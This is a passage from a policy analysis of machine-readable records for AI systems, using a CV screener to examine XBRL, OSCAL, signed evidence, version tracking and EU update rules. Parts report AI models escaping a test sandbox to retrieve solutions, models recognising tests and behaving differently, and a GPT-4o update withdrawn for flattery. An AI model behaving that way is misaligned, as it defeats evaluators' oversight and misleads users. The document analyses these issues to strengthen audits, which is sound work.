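Letting each office choose its own measures also makes products harder to compare. Suppose the EU's office required providers to report accuracy, New York's required selection rates and South Korea's required neither. A screener sold only in New York and one sold only in Seoul might then have no test results in common, even if both were in registers built on the same data model. Buckley and colleagues want offices to be free to choose and the public to be able to compare products worldwide, but comparison gets harder as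 the offices' choices diverge. A large core would make comparison easier, but every added field gives some government or company a reason to stay out, and small providers would have to pay for tests that none of their customers need.

A sensible compromise is for the core to specify how a fact must be reported without requiring providers to report it. For example, a provider would not have to report selection results, but if it did, it would have to give the numbers tested and selected in each group and define "selected". This would take little extra work, since anyone who has calculated a rate already has the counts, and it would make voluntary results from different countries comparable. Providers could still leave these fields empty, so governments that want to compare products across borders would have to agree on a few measures that they all require.

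### What happened in financial reporting

Buckley and colleagues offer XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) as proof that a shared data model can allow for local variation. In an XBRL report, every figure in a company's accounts has a machine-readable tag, such as one for equity. The published list of tags is called a taxonomy. According to CPA Australia, an accountancy body, most jurisdictions that use the international accounting standards have adapted those standards' taxonomy to local needs. Some also let companies create their own tags. XBRL has spread, but researchers have studied whether this flexibility made accounts harder to compare.

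Most of their evidence comes from the United States, where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring XBRL in 2009, starting with the largest companies. Companies could create a custom tag only if the standard list had no suitable one. *Flex or Break?* examined custom tags from the first 15 months and found that 40% were unnecessary because a standard tag with the same meaning existed. Another 21% split or combined standard tags. Only 30% were for new concepts, and many of those were variants of existing ones.

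Dhole, Lobo and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of the SEC's XBRL mandate on financial reporting comparability*, found that companies' accounts became less comparable in the first years after the SEC required XBRL, and that companies with more custom tags had less comparable accounts. Selling and administrative expenses, which leave companies a lot of discretion, became less comparable, while the comparability of depreciation did not change. Ma, in *When more is less*, also found that custom tags reduced comparability, beyond the effect of complicated accounts, and linked them to missing figures in the databases that commercial data vendors compile from the reports.

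Custom tags also had benefits. *Extended XBRL Tags and Financial Analysts' Forecast Error and Dispersion* reports that analysts made more accurate forecasts for companies that used more custom tags. The improvement came from tags in the footnotes, where companies explain their particular circumstances. Forecasts were slightly worse for companies that used more custom tags in the main financial statements. *The Impact of Extensions in XBRL Disclosure on Financial Information Environment* found that custom tags worsened the information available about companies in the early years but improved it later, which suggests that companies and readers learned how to use them.

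Custom tags probably did harm comparability, especially where a company used one in place of a standard tag. A simple correlation could exaggerate the harm, because companies with unusual businesses need more custom tags and would be hard to compare anyway. Ma tried to separate the effect of the tags from that of the unusual businesses by using differences in when companies adopted a newer form of XBRL. The footnote results suggest that custom entries are fine for explaining local circumstances but a poor choice for core figures. An AI record would then let providers add their own entries on, say, how they trained their reviewers, but not define their own version of the selection rate.

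Telling companies to use custom tags sparingly had a limited effect. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), a collection of yearly staff reviews, reports that custom tags made up about 18% of the tags it counted in annual reports in 2017 and between 19% and 21% in 2020, depending on the type of company. In 2024, the rate stayed flat for the largest companies and fell for every other type. Scrutiny may work better than a general rule. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* found that companies with weak internal controls were more likely to create custom tags, and that companies cut back after the SEC looked into their reports.

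The EU added a technical safeguard called anchoring, which requires a company that creates a custom tag to link it to a standard tag with a wider or narrower meaning, so that readers know roughly where it belongs. XBRL International's *Enhancing Comparability with Anchoring* (2024) explains that the links also show which standard tags are missing. In a sample of 3,100 European reports, companies had linked more than 900 custom tags to "equity". When analysts grouped these by wording, "hybrid capital" appeared repeatedly, making it a candidate for a standard tag.

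An AI standard could adopt the same rule. New York's impact ratio would have to link to the core's selection counts, and a Korean field for high-impact status would link to the core's field for intended purpose. If ten jurisdictions added similar fields under the same core entry, the core's maintainers would have good reason to consider adding a shared one. The NIST draft doesn't require such links for new top-level fields, and it also allows individual organisations to add their own fields, which caused trouble in XBRL.

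These studies are less informative about national additions, which are the closer parallel to profiles. All the providers in one country would use the same profile, so comparability would suffer only across borders, which the studies of US reports didn't measure. Japan is about to try national additions with sustainability reports. XBRL International's *Japan signals global alignment with ISSB's XBRL taxonomy* describes a plan by the country's financial regulator to import the international taxonomy and extend it only for Japanese needs. XBRL International supported the plan, arguing that a separate Japanese taxonomy would "fragment comparability" and that two taxonomies side by side would confuse everyone. The regulator confirmed the approach in November 2025, according to XBRL International's *Japan progresses with 2027 EDINET taxonomy plans* (2025), but companies won't use the new taxonomy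 until 2027.

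## Attaching test results and evidence

A common core can make every provider report selection counts in the same way, but readers still have to take the provider's word for the numbers. "Version 2.1 selected 21 of 150 women" is only an assertion until someone outside the company has the means to find out that it is wrong. An auditor would need the test CVs, the exact version of the screener with its instructions and yes-or-no rule, the program that counted the results, and the screener's decision on each applicant. The record can point to these without containing them:

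```
"evidence": {
  "system_version": "2.1",
  "test_data_hash": "[code]",
  "counting_program_hash": "[code]",
  "decisions": "[link for auditors]",
  "run_by": "[name]",
  "run_on": "[date]",
  "signature": "[code]"
}
```

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, so the auditor can tell whether the CVs it received are the ones the provider named. The list of individual decisions is probably the most useful item, because with it and the CVs, the auditor can recount the totals and check whether the gap between men and women comes from a single occupation.

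### How OSCAL organises an assessment

Security auditors have worked on the same problem for years. NIST's OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language) is a format for recording security requirements and whether a system meets them. Each requirement or safeguard, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins, is called a control. *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025) lists seven kinds of OSCAL document in three layers. The last column below shows what each might contain for the CV screener if a customer insisted on the four-fifths rule.

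| Layer | Document | For the CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Catalogue: a library of controls | The four-fifths rule, among other requirements |
| Control | Profile: the controls chosen for one context | Those that apply to hiring tools |
| Implementation | Component definition: how one component meets controls | What the licensed model's maker has done about bias |
| Implementation | System security plan: how the whole system meets them | The yes-or-no rule and the recruiters' review |
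| Assessment | Assessment plan: what to test, when and how | 350 CVs, and what counts as "selected" |
| Assessment | Assessment results: values, times and verdicts | A ratio of 0.70, which fails |
| Assessment | Plan of action and milestones: how to fix failures | A deadline for reducing the gap |

OSCAL profiles select controls, whereas the profiles for a common core add requirements. Each OSCAL document refers to those in the layers below it. NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language* page explains that a reader can trace a failed test back to its control. OSCAL files can be converted between JSON, XML and YAML without losing information.

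The design is sound, but few companies have used it where uptake was most expected. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, helped NIST develop OSCAL. In 2025, FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorisations under its established procedure, and no provider submitted OSCAL. Providers still wrote a paragraph for each control for officials to read. FedRAMP notes that when NIST reviewed agencies' security plans in 1990, it could not tell whether they were real plans or paperwork produced on request.

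In early 2026, FedRAMP proposed requiring machine-readable files from every provider, with OSCAL as one accepted format. Most commenters worried about the complexity. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) therefore limited the full requirement to the highest security class and moved the deadlines to 2027. The rules FedRAMP (2026) published in June rely mainly on its own lightweight JSON schemas, and FedRAMP describes OSCAL as optional in some cases.

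### Sixteen additions for AI

Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, propose using OSCAL for AI rules as well. Part of their argument is that FedRAMP requires OSCAL for all cloud services, which FedRAMP's own figures contradict. The proposal doesn't depend on that claim, though. OSCAL already lets authors attach named properties to a control, and the researchers define 16 new ones:

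- four for what to check: the metric, the comparison, the threshold, and whether the target is a dataset, a model or a system
- five for when and how: the stage of the system's life, the period covered, whether the check is automatic, how serious a failure is, and what should happen after one
- four that link the control to a risk, a countermeasure, a company policy and an objective
- three for the grounds: why the threshold is reasonable, how much remaining risk the company accepts, and whom it consulted

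Software that doesn't recognise a property ignores it, so existing OSCAL tools can still read the file. In shortened form, the researchers' control for gender bias in a credit-scoring system looks like this:

```
control-id: credit-data-bias
metric_key: disparate_impact
operator: ">="
threshold: "0.8"
threshold_justification: "EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)"
lifecycle_phase: training
enforcement_mode: block
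risk_id: R-042
```

The metric is the same kind of ratio as New York's impact ratio. "Block" means that a failure stops the training run, while the milder settings only send a warning or log the failure. The justification is especially useful because without it, a company could choose a threshold it already knows it will pass and not explain the choice.

Once a developer adds a few lines to the training program, the researchers' software reads the policy file, calculates each metric, compares it with the threshold and writes an OSCAL results file. For each failure, it also adds an entry to a plan of action. While the program runs, the software stores hashes of the data and the model, a CycloneDX list of the software components, and details of the hardware and carbon emissions, so nobody has to reconstruct this evidence for an auditor months later.

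### The credit-scoring case

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the software on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. They trained a simple statistical model to separate good credit risks from bad ones and set five controls, three for the data and two for the trained model.

| Control | Applied to | Result | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between good and bad risks | Data | 0.429 | 0.20 | Pass |
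| Gender ratio | Data | 0.818 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Age ratio | Data | 0.286 | 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy | Model | 0.795 | 0.70 | Pass |
| Gender difference | Model | 0.012 | below 0.10 | Pass |

The table gives a gender ratio of 0.818, just above the threshold. But the text gives "positive rates" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and 27.68 ÷ 35.16 is 0.787, which fails. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy or define "positive". In the full dataset, 109 of the 310 women and 191 of the 690 men are labelled bad credit risks. These are exactly the percentages in the text, so "positive" apparently means a bad risk.

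But the four-fifths rule compares rates of favourable outcomes. The share of good risks is 64.8% among women and 72.3% among men, a ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold. The same control therefore has three possible values, one of them below the threshold. The 0.818 may come from a subset of the data. If the results had included the counts and a definition of "positive", readers could have worked out which value was correct.

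The age ratio failed clearly. The software recorded the value and the threshold and opened an entry in the plan of action. With the control set to "block", training would have stopped there. The researchers carried on and corrected for gender alone, by giving each applicant a weight:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

Each applicant's weight is the share that applicants of the same gender and credit risk label would have if gender and credit risk were unrelated, divided by their actual share. In the full dataset, women labelled a bad risk would each have a weight of 0.85, and men labelled a bad risk would each have a weight of 1.08. After training with these weights, the gender difference was only 0.012.

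The age problem remained, and the researchers say a later round would have to deal with it before anyone sold the system. But their policy has no age control for the trained model. The model's results were two passes and no open risks, so a customer who received only those results would have no reason to ask about age.

The accuracy control is also easy to pass. Its threshold is 70%, and a program that approved everybody would reach it, because 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks. The model's accuracy is 79.5%, but a bank that saw only "pass" would learn very little.

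All the result files were valid under NIST's schema, which can check that a ratio is in the right field but not whether its value is correct. The same limit applies to the faulty confidence interval in OWASP's guide.

The lead author, Rodrigo Cilla Ugarte, founded Venturalítica, which develops the software, and the paper declares this interest. The code is open, so others can repeat the case, but the paper reports no trial with an outside auditor or regulator.

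In a second case, the team used a model that it had downloaded, not trained, like the CV screener's provider. The model marks organs and bones in CT scans. The researchers report that the software produced 37 rows of results for different groups of patients, but they don't give the scores. They leave language models to future work. The screener's provider could still write a control for its selection rates, and the software would then record 0.70 as a failure, but the team did not try the format on a system like the screener.

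### What hashes and signatures can prove

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues use the hash function SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. Changing one letter in one CV produces a completely different code, and SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same code.

To sign a record, the provider's software calculates the record's hash and combines it with a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A signed statement like this, called an attestation, ties a record or test result to a named party and shows that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

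If someone changes "21 of 150 women" to "31 of 150" in a signed record, the signature check fails and the reader knows that something is wrong. But if the provider typed 31 before signing, the check succeeds. Wasi and colleagues point out that signed hashes guarantee a record's integrity but not its truthfulness. They want independent auditors to repeat the tests on data with the same hashes, though even a successful repeat leaves some questions open.

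| Evidence | What a reader can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The key's holder signed exactly this record | Whether the figures are correct |
| Hash of the test CVs | The auditor has the file that the provider named | Whether the provider tested the screener on it |
| Timestamp from an outside service | The file existed by that date | Whether there were other, less flattering tests |
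| Decision on each applicant | The totals add up | Whether version 2.1 made those decisions |
| Repeat test by an auditor | Version 2.1 gives this result on these CVs | Whether the CVs resemble those of real applicants |

A signature also proves only that someone used the key. Readers need a trusted body to confirm whose key it is, and a thief could sign with a stolen one. Similarly, the AI Act's requirement for signed test reports establishes who is responsible for a test, which is useful in a dispute, but it doesn't ensure that the test was sound.

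If the licensed model runs only on its maker's servers, the screener's provider has no file to hash and needs an attestation from the maker about which model was running on the day of the test. Language models can also give different answers to the same input. An auditor who repeated the test might find that the screener selected 22 women instead of 21, even if no one had cheated, so the record should include the model's settings and the expected variation.

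Selective reporting is harder to detect. If the screener's true selection rates are 20% for men and 14% for women, about 30% of tests with 200 men and 150 women would, by chance, show a women's rate at least 0.80 times the men's. A provider that ran five such tests on fresh applicants and signed only the best would have a better than 80% chance of publishing a passing result with a genuine signature and correct hashes.

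The provider could make this less likely by publishing a timestamped assessment plan before the test. OSCAL keeps the plan separate from the results, so this would take little extra work. But it wouldn't rule out secret rehearsals. An auditor who chooses the applicants gives much better protection. FedRAMP requires an independent assessment from the previous three months for new certifications in every class but the lowest. It still holds the provider responsible for the accuracy of what the assessor supplies.

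### How standardised measures lose their value

If every auditor chose different applicants, nobody could tell whether one screener was better than another or had faced an easier test. A standardised measure solves this by testing every product the same way on the same data, but developers who know the test can prepare for it.

The simplest problem is that the test data may end up in the training data. Buckley and colleagues mention that GPT-4, a general-purpose model, did well on published exams but worse on tests from outside its training data. The CV screener's provider might not know about such an overlap, because Annex XII entitles the provider to information about the type and origin of the licensed model's training data, but not to the data. Comparing hashes would find only exact copies, since a reformatted CV has a different hash.

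A provider can also tune its product to the test. It could adjust the screener's instructions until the benchmark showed a ratio of 0.80, without making the screener any fairer to the applicants its customers get. A different measure wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Buckley and colleagues suggest influence scores for registers, but they cite research showing that developers can also manipulate the common methods of calculating those scores.

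Under one proposal, developers would know the goals and structure of a test but not its contents, and AI offices would add new data periodically, for example every year. Each office would also split its data into two similar halves. It would publish one half, which developers could use to test their own products. It would keep the other confidential and use it only on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to the outside world.

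The office could then compare its own result on the public half with the one the provider reported. A difference would mean that the provider made a mistake or invented the figure. If the two results agree but the system does worse on the confidential half, the developer has probably trained on the public data or tuned the product to it. Buckley and colleagues stress that either gap can have an innocent cause and is a reason to investigate.

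This is a good design for large tests, but in small ones a gap between the two halves could easily be due to chance. Suppose the screener judges 80% of applicants correctly in the public half and 75% in the confidential half. With 175 applicants in each, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, the office would need about 1,100 applicants in each half. It would also need separate data for every intended use, and Buckley and colleagues accept that collecting them would be slow and expensive.

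The air gap is the harder part for products like the CV screener. Buckley and colleagues' cheaper, automated tests run online, with the office's server sending questions and the developer's system answering them. A developer could save the questions, so the office can't use its confidential data this way. The office would need a complete copy of the screener on its own machines, including the licensed model, which the provider may have no right or ability to hand over. The model's maker would have to cooperate, and the copy could never again communicate with any outside system.

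Weaker isolation may not be enough for the most capable systems. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI models escaped from a restricted test environment. They exploited unknown security flaws, got into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and retrieved the test solutions. A screener that can only read a CV and answer yes or no has far less opportunity to do this. But for agents that can run programs, the incident strongly supports using a physical air gap and keeping the answers off any machine they can reach.

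### Systems that recognise a test

Keeping test data secret doesn't help if a system can detect a test from the form of the questions. Some AI models do detect tests and then behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Buckley and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this point. They recommend making tests resemble real use, as the UK's AI Security Institute tries to do, and publishing a separate measure of how often a model detects that it is being tested.

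Publishing how often a model recognised that it was being tested is worthwhile, but the figure is hard to interpret. Researchers usually search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. The figure also doesn't show how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. A model that noticed half its tests and behaved the same in all of them would be less worrying than one that noticed a tenth and behaved well only in those.

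A common way to test hiring tools for bias is to submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. This isolates the effect of the name, but the test is easy to detect, at least if the same model receives both CVs together. To make it harder to detect, the tool's provider could submit the CVs weeks apart, mixed with ordinary applications.

Buckley and colleagues expect the fear of exposure to discourage deliberate cheating, and they point to Volkswagen's emissions scandal. But the company sold cars for years with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they were running. Researchers eventually uncovered the cheating by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

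New York's preference for data from a hiring tool's real use works in a similar way, because real applications don't look like a test. But this data is less suitable for comparing products, since one employer's applicants may be much better qualified than another's. An AI office could therefore ask for both the standardised test result and the selection counts from real use, keep them in separate fields, and send an auditor when the gap between them is larger than differences between applicants can explain.

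## Identifying versions and keeping records current

A test of version 2.1 is of little use to an employer running a different version of the CV screener, so the employer needs a way to match the record to the product. Amironesei and Dunietz's NIST templates require only one field, which must contain enough information for a reader to tell whether a given model or dataset is the one described.

### Names, version numbers and hashes

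A model's name alone is often not enough to identify its version. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score for its model Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version that developers could download, but both had "Maverick" in their names.

A version number is more useful if the provider changes it whenever the product changes. By a common software convention, going from 2.1 to 3.0 signals a major change and going from 2.1 to 2.2 a minor one. Developers of open models have often been careless about versioning. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 57% of major versions and 65% of minor ones were missing from their owners' repositories, so nobody could compare them with later versions. Model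 cards changed in 71% of the comparisons between major versions. In the other 29%, the new version kept the old card.

The record also needs its own version number. If the provider corrects a typing error in the record, the screener is still version 2.1, but readers should be able to tell the corrected record from the old one. The stricter profile in the NIST draft's annex requires this number but only recommends a version number for the model.

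A hash of the file that holds a model's parameters, also called its weights, identifies the file exactly. But saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash without changing what the model does. The screener can also behave differently while the hash stays the same, because its instructions and yes-or-no rule are stored elsewhere. The record therefore needs a separate entry for each part:

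```
"product": "CV screener",
"version": "2.1",
"record_version": "5",
"licensed_model": { "version": "[name and date]", "weights_hash": null },
"instructions_hash": "[code]",
"decision_rule_hash": "[code]"
```

### Models behind an online service

The field for the hash of the weights is empty in this example because the licensed model runs on its maker's servers. Even if the maker published a hash, the screener's provider couldn't check that the servers were running the matching weights.

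Companies that sell access to models online usually let customers choose a fixed version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) warns that these companies may still change the software or hardware behind that version, or modify the model itself, for example after someone finds a way around its safeguards. Customers can look for such changes in the probabilities that some services return, which show how likely the model considered each token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, but after allowing for that, the researchers could detect even a single step of additional training. Each request needed only one token of input and one of output.

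This method shows that something changed, but not whether the service was running the right model to begin with. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a way to check this for models with public weights, and its test can detect a compressed copy. The paper also warns that a dishonest company could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

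A company might also send some of its customers' requests to another model, which a customer could not detect from a single answer. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this using only the text that a service returns. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from a different model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. That is impressive for a test that uses only text, but a customer who ran it every month with a 6.9% false-alarm rate would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

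Such tests are difficult to base on text because a company can change a model's style by adding its own instructions. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that these instructions cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest companies. Its own test examines which tools an AI agent chooses in set situations, and it correctly told apart all 630 pairs of models in the paper's experiments. This method doesn't help with the CV screener, which doesn't choose between tools.

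A simpler option is for the screener's provider to save the decision on each of its 350 test CVs and run them again every week. If two or three decisions normally differ and one week 20 do, something has probably changed. The provider would still have to ask the model's maker what changed, and it could miss a change that affects only occupations outside the test.

### From company identifiers to AI identifiers

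Buckley and colleagues want to model the shared identifiers in their plan on the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for companies and other organisations that take part in financial transactions. When the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators and other banks struggled to work out who had dealings with its many subsidiaries, partly because databases listed them under different names. The G20 then backed a common code, which the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) has overseen since 2014.

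The foundation accredits organizations around the world, such as stock exchanges, data companies and business registries, to issue the codes. The issuer checks that the applicant has no code yet, compares its details with an official source such as a national company register, and publishes them in a free database along with the applicant's parent companies. The first four characters of the code identify the issuer, and the last two are check digits that catch most typing errors. The holder must confirm its details every year. If it doesn't, the code still identifies it, but the database marks the entry as lapsed so readers know the details may be old.

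Buckley and colleagues describe this as delegating governance to local jurisdictions, but many of the issuers are private, and companies can often use an issuer in another country. This makes the plan easier to start. For example, the CV screener could get an identifier even though New York City and South Korea have no AI office to issue one.

The provider could already use an LEI for itself. Extending the scheme to its product would take several additions:

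- A rule for what gets a code. A company legally exists from the day it is registered, but an AI system has no such date. One workable rule would give the product a permanent code and each version a code under it.
- Something for issuers to check. No official source lists AI systems in the way that company registers list companies, so issuers would need hashes or test access, or would have to trust the provider.
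- Links between codes. The LEI database connects a company to its parents, and an AI database would have to connect screener 2.1 to the exact version of the licensed model.
- Faster updates. Yearly confirmation suits a company's address but not a product that changes every month.
- A reason to take part. The LEI spread because financial regulators required it. Since 2018, for example, EU investment firms have needed a company's LEI before they can trade on its behalf.

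Most of these additions are administrative, and none looks technically hard. Checking is the weakest point, because a code issued without verifying the provider's claims would reliably identify a record but would not be evidence that the record matched the product.

### Changes that make a record false

Every entry for version 2.1 may be correct on the day of release and wrong a few months later.

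| Change | Who usually makes it | Does it change the hash of the weights? | What may become false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Model's maker or screener's provider | Yes | Training data, all test results |
| New system prompt (the screener's standing instructions) | Screener's provider | No | Purpose, selection rates |
| Changed filter or yes-or-no rule | Provider, or employer through the settings | No | Selection rates, limits |
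| New upstream model | Model's maker | Yes, but customers of an online service can't see it | Components, all test results |
| New reference documents | Provider or employer | No | Accuracy |
| Different applicants | Nobody | No | Suitability, accuracy, selection rates |

The last change is the easiest to miss because the product itself stays the same. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) gives the example of Zillow, an American property company that used an algorithm to find and buy undervalued houses. When the housing market changed unexpectedly during the pandemic, Zillow made heavy losses and closed the programme. An employer that had used the CV screener to hire accountants could have a similar problem if it started using it to hire nurses.

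### When the EU treats an update as a new system

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system already on the market undergoes a "substantial modification", but not after every update. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. The Act then treats the modified system as a new one. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider set out in advance aren't substantial modifications.

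Version 2.1 has had no such assessment, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. Its grace period depends on whether its design changes "significantly". Under Recital 177 of the Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies the test to a similar product. A retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the tool to judge employees for promotion as well, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are probably a substantial modification. Schnurr finds four smaller changes harder to classify:

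- using the tool for all of the retailer's vacancies
- retraining it on the past year's applications
- adjusting the scoring weights and the cut-off for the shortlist
- replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one that significantly affects accuracy

A provider has more freedom to make changes later if its original assessment planned for model upgrades and set limits on how far the results could move, so it has a reason to define the assessment broadly. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, but suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial one, which would make a narrow rule harder to exploit. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, has Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com among its members, and they would benefit from a narrow rule.

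If the employer makes the substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply the information and technical access that the employer needs to comply.

Under a separate rule, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rough threshold for this, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

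Few companies that adapt a model will reach this threshold. Suppose the licensed model's maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and the screener's provider trained it further on 10,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each. Those 10 million tokens would be less than a millionth of the original training. The provider would still be responsible for the screener as a high-risk system, and even this small amount of training could change which applicants it selects.

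### One model update, from the maker to the employer

Suppose the licensed model's maker replaces it in March 2028, and the screener's provider releases version 2.2 with the new model. The news should travel as follows:

1. The model's maker updates its technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, and the information that it must give to companies building on the model. If California's laws cover the new model, it also publishes a new training data summary and transparency report.
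2. The maker tells the screener's provider about the replacement. Schnurr finds the AI Act largely silent on how companies in a supply chain should notify one another. The provider therefore needs a contract that sets a notice period and keeps the old model available while it tests the new one.
3. The provider repeats its tests and decides whether the design has changed significantly. If so, the grace period ends, and the provider must meet the high-risk requirements before selling version 2.2 in the EU.
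4. The provider sends employers the new version number and test results, with new instructions for use if the high-risk rules now apply.
5. Employers in New York City check whether their bias audit still covers the tool. They must publish the date on which they started using the audited tool, but the law doesn't say whether a screener with a new model is still the same tool. A new audit would be the cautious choice.
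6. For South Korea, the provider revises its explanation of the screener's results and its other safety documents. The notice that the product runs on AI can stay the same.

The duties are weaker in the other direction. Schnurr finds no direct duty to tell the original provider when another company modifies its system. If an employer changed the screener's cut-off, the provider might keep publishing selection rates that no longer applied to that employer, so the contract should also require the employer to report such changes.

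Much of the record stays the same:

| Field | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Product identifier and intended use | [code], [purpose] | Unchanged |
| Licensed model | [old version] | [new version] |
| Instructions | [hash] | Unchanged, unless the new model needs different ones |
| Test result | 40 of 200 men, 21 of 150 women | "Not yet tested", then the new counts |
| Change log | [earlier changes] | Date of and reason for the new model |

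The test result needs the most care, because if the provider copied the old counts into the new record as a placeholder, readers would take them for results of version 2.2. The provider should also keep the record for version 2.1, with the date that version went out of use, because a woman whom the screener rejected in February 2028 would need the old record.

### Late and altered cards

Large AI companies have not always kept their records current. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but published its system card that August. When it added image generation in March 2025, it published a separate addendum, which let readers see what was new without losing the original. A month later, OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT under the same name, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The GPT-4o system card available that week did not mention this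 behaviour.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental, but people were already using the model. A similar delay could now violate California's SB 53.

Publishers are often right to change a card after release, because new evidence arrives and authors find mistakes. But if they overwrite the old text without a date or explanation, an auditor can't tell what customers knew when they bought the product. Amironesei and Dunietz advise publishers to state when they last updated a record that includes information from after release, and to consider how to store and label old versions. The annex to their model template has an optional change log.

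### Governance-as-Code

Even a company that publishes on time may not notice that its product has changed. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examined a chatbot that gave regulated advice using information it retrieved from 84,000 documents. The company rebuilt this collection three times in six weeks without reassessing the chatbot. On a fixed set of 500 questions, the share of answers with invented information rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, an increase too large to attribute to chance. The model's weights did not change, and nobody updated the chatbot's FactSheet.

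Paul and Nandy argue that there was no reassessment because the AI Act doesn't count a change as a substantial modification if the weights stay the same. That reading is doubtful, because the Act's definition of substantial modification doesn't mention weights, and Schnurr includes additional data sources and revised system prompts among the changes that could affect compliance.

Their software turns requirements of the Act into 43 pass-or-fail checks, some run before release and others while people are using the system. To detect changes in behaviour, the software monitors for shifts in the system's outputs, changed reference documents, edited prompt templates, changes to add-on parameters, and new abilities. It detects changed reference documents by comparing their hashes with those from the last assessment. Depending on the signal, the software starts an automatic test within four hours,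 starts that test and calls for a human review within 48 hours, or requires a full reassessment.

The software also uses the provider's own documentation to set the pass mark for resistance to attacks:

minimum pass rate = the higher of (required floor) and (documented rate − permitted drop)

If the documentation gives a rate of 95% and the permitted drop is three percentage points, the system must reach 92%, even if the floor is 90%. A provider that publishes a high figure therefore fails the check if performance later falls to the floor.

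Paul and Nandy compared the software with a manual audit by legal and engineering experts on two systems. Both methods found the same eight problems in the chatbot, but the work took 72 hours by hand and 18 with the software, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing failures. Both also found the same four problems in a program that writes marketing text. Running all the checks added about 45 minutes to the chatbot's release process.

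The time saved is substantial, but the test covered only two systems. Paul and Nandy don't report how many false alarms the software raised, or whether they wrote the checks before they knew the audit's findings. In addition, three of the four problems with the marketing program concern rules for high-risk systems, but the program wasn't high-risk.

The company reviewed 50 of its chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, which the software flagged as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality. That finding depends on what counts as detecting a deviation, which is not stated. If 5% of answers were bad, a random sample of 50 would include at least one bad answer 92% of the time, and a sample of 59 would do so 95% of the time. Measuring the rate of bad answers precisely would take a much larger sample.

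For the CV screener, none of the five signals directly tracks a new upstream model or a different group of applicants, although either might show up as a shift in the outputs. The provider could list its own warning signs in the record: a changed hash, a notice from the model's maker, an unusual number of different decisions in the weekly rerun, or applications for an occupation that the test didn't cover. Its software could then mark the selection rates as out of date until someone repeated the test.

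## Deciding what to disclose and to whom

Employers, auditors, authorities and job applicants all need an up-to-date record of the CV screener, but they are entitled to see different parts of it. For each field in its master record, the provider can set rules for whether each type of reader sees the full value, a less precise version or nothing. Software can then use these rules to produce a version for each reader.

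Amironesei and Dunietz allow for such tiered access, in which some readers must register or get approval first, but they prefer as few barriers as the organisation's aims permit. They also warn that collecting documentation can copy sensitive data to places with weaker access controls. The master record therefore needs at least as much protection as its most sensitive item.

### Trade secrets and the fields companies withhold

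Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't easily get it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act has nearly the same test. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

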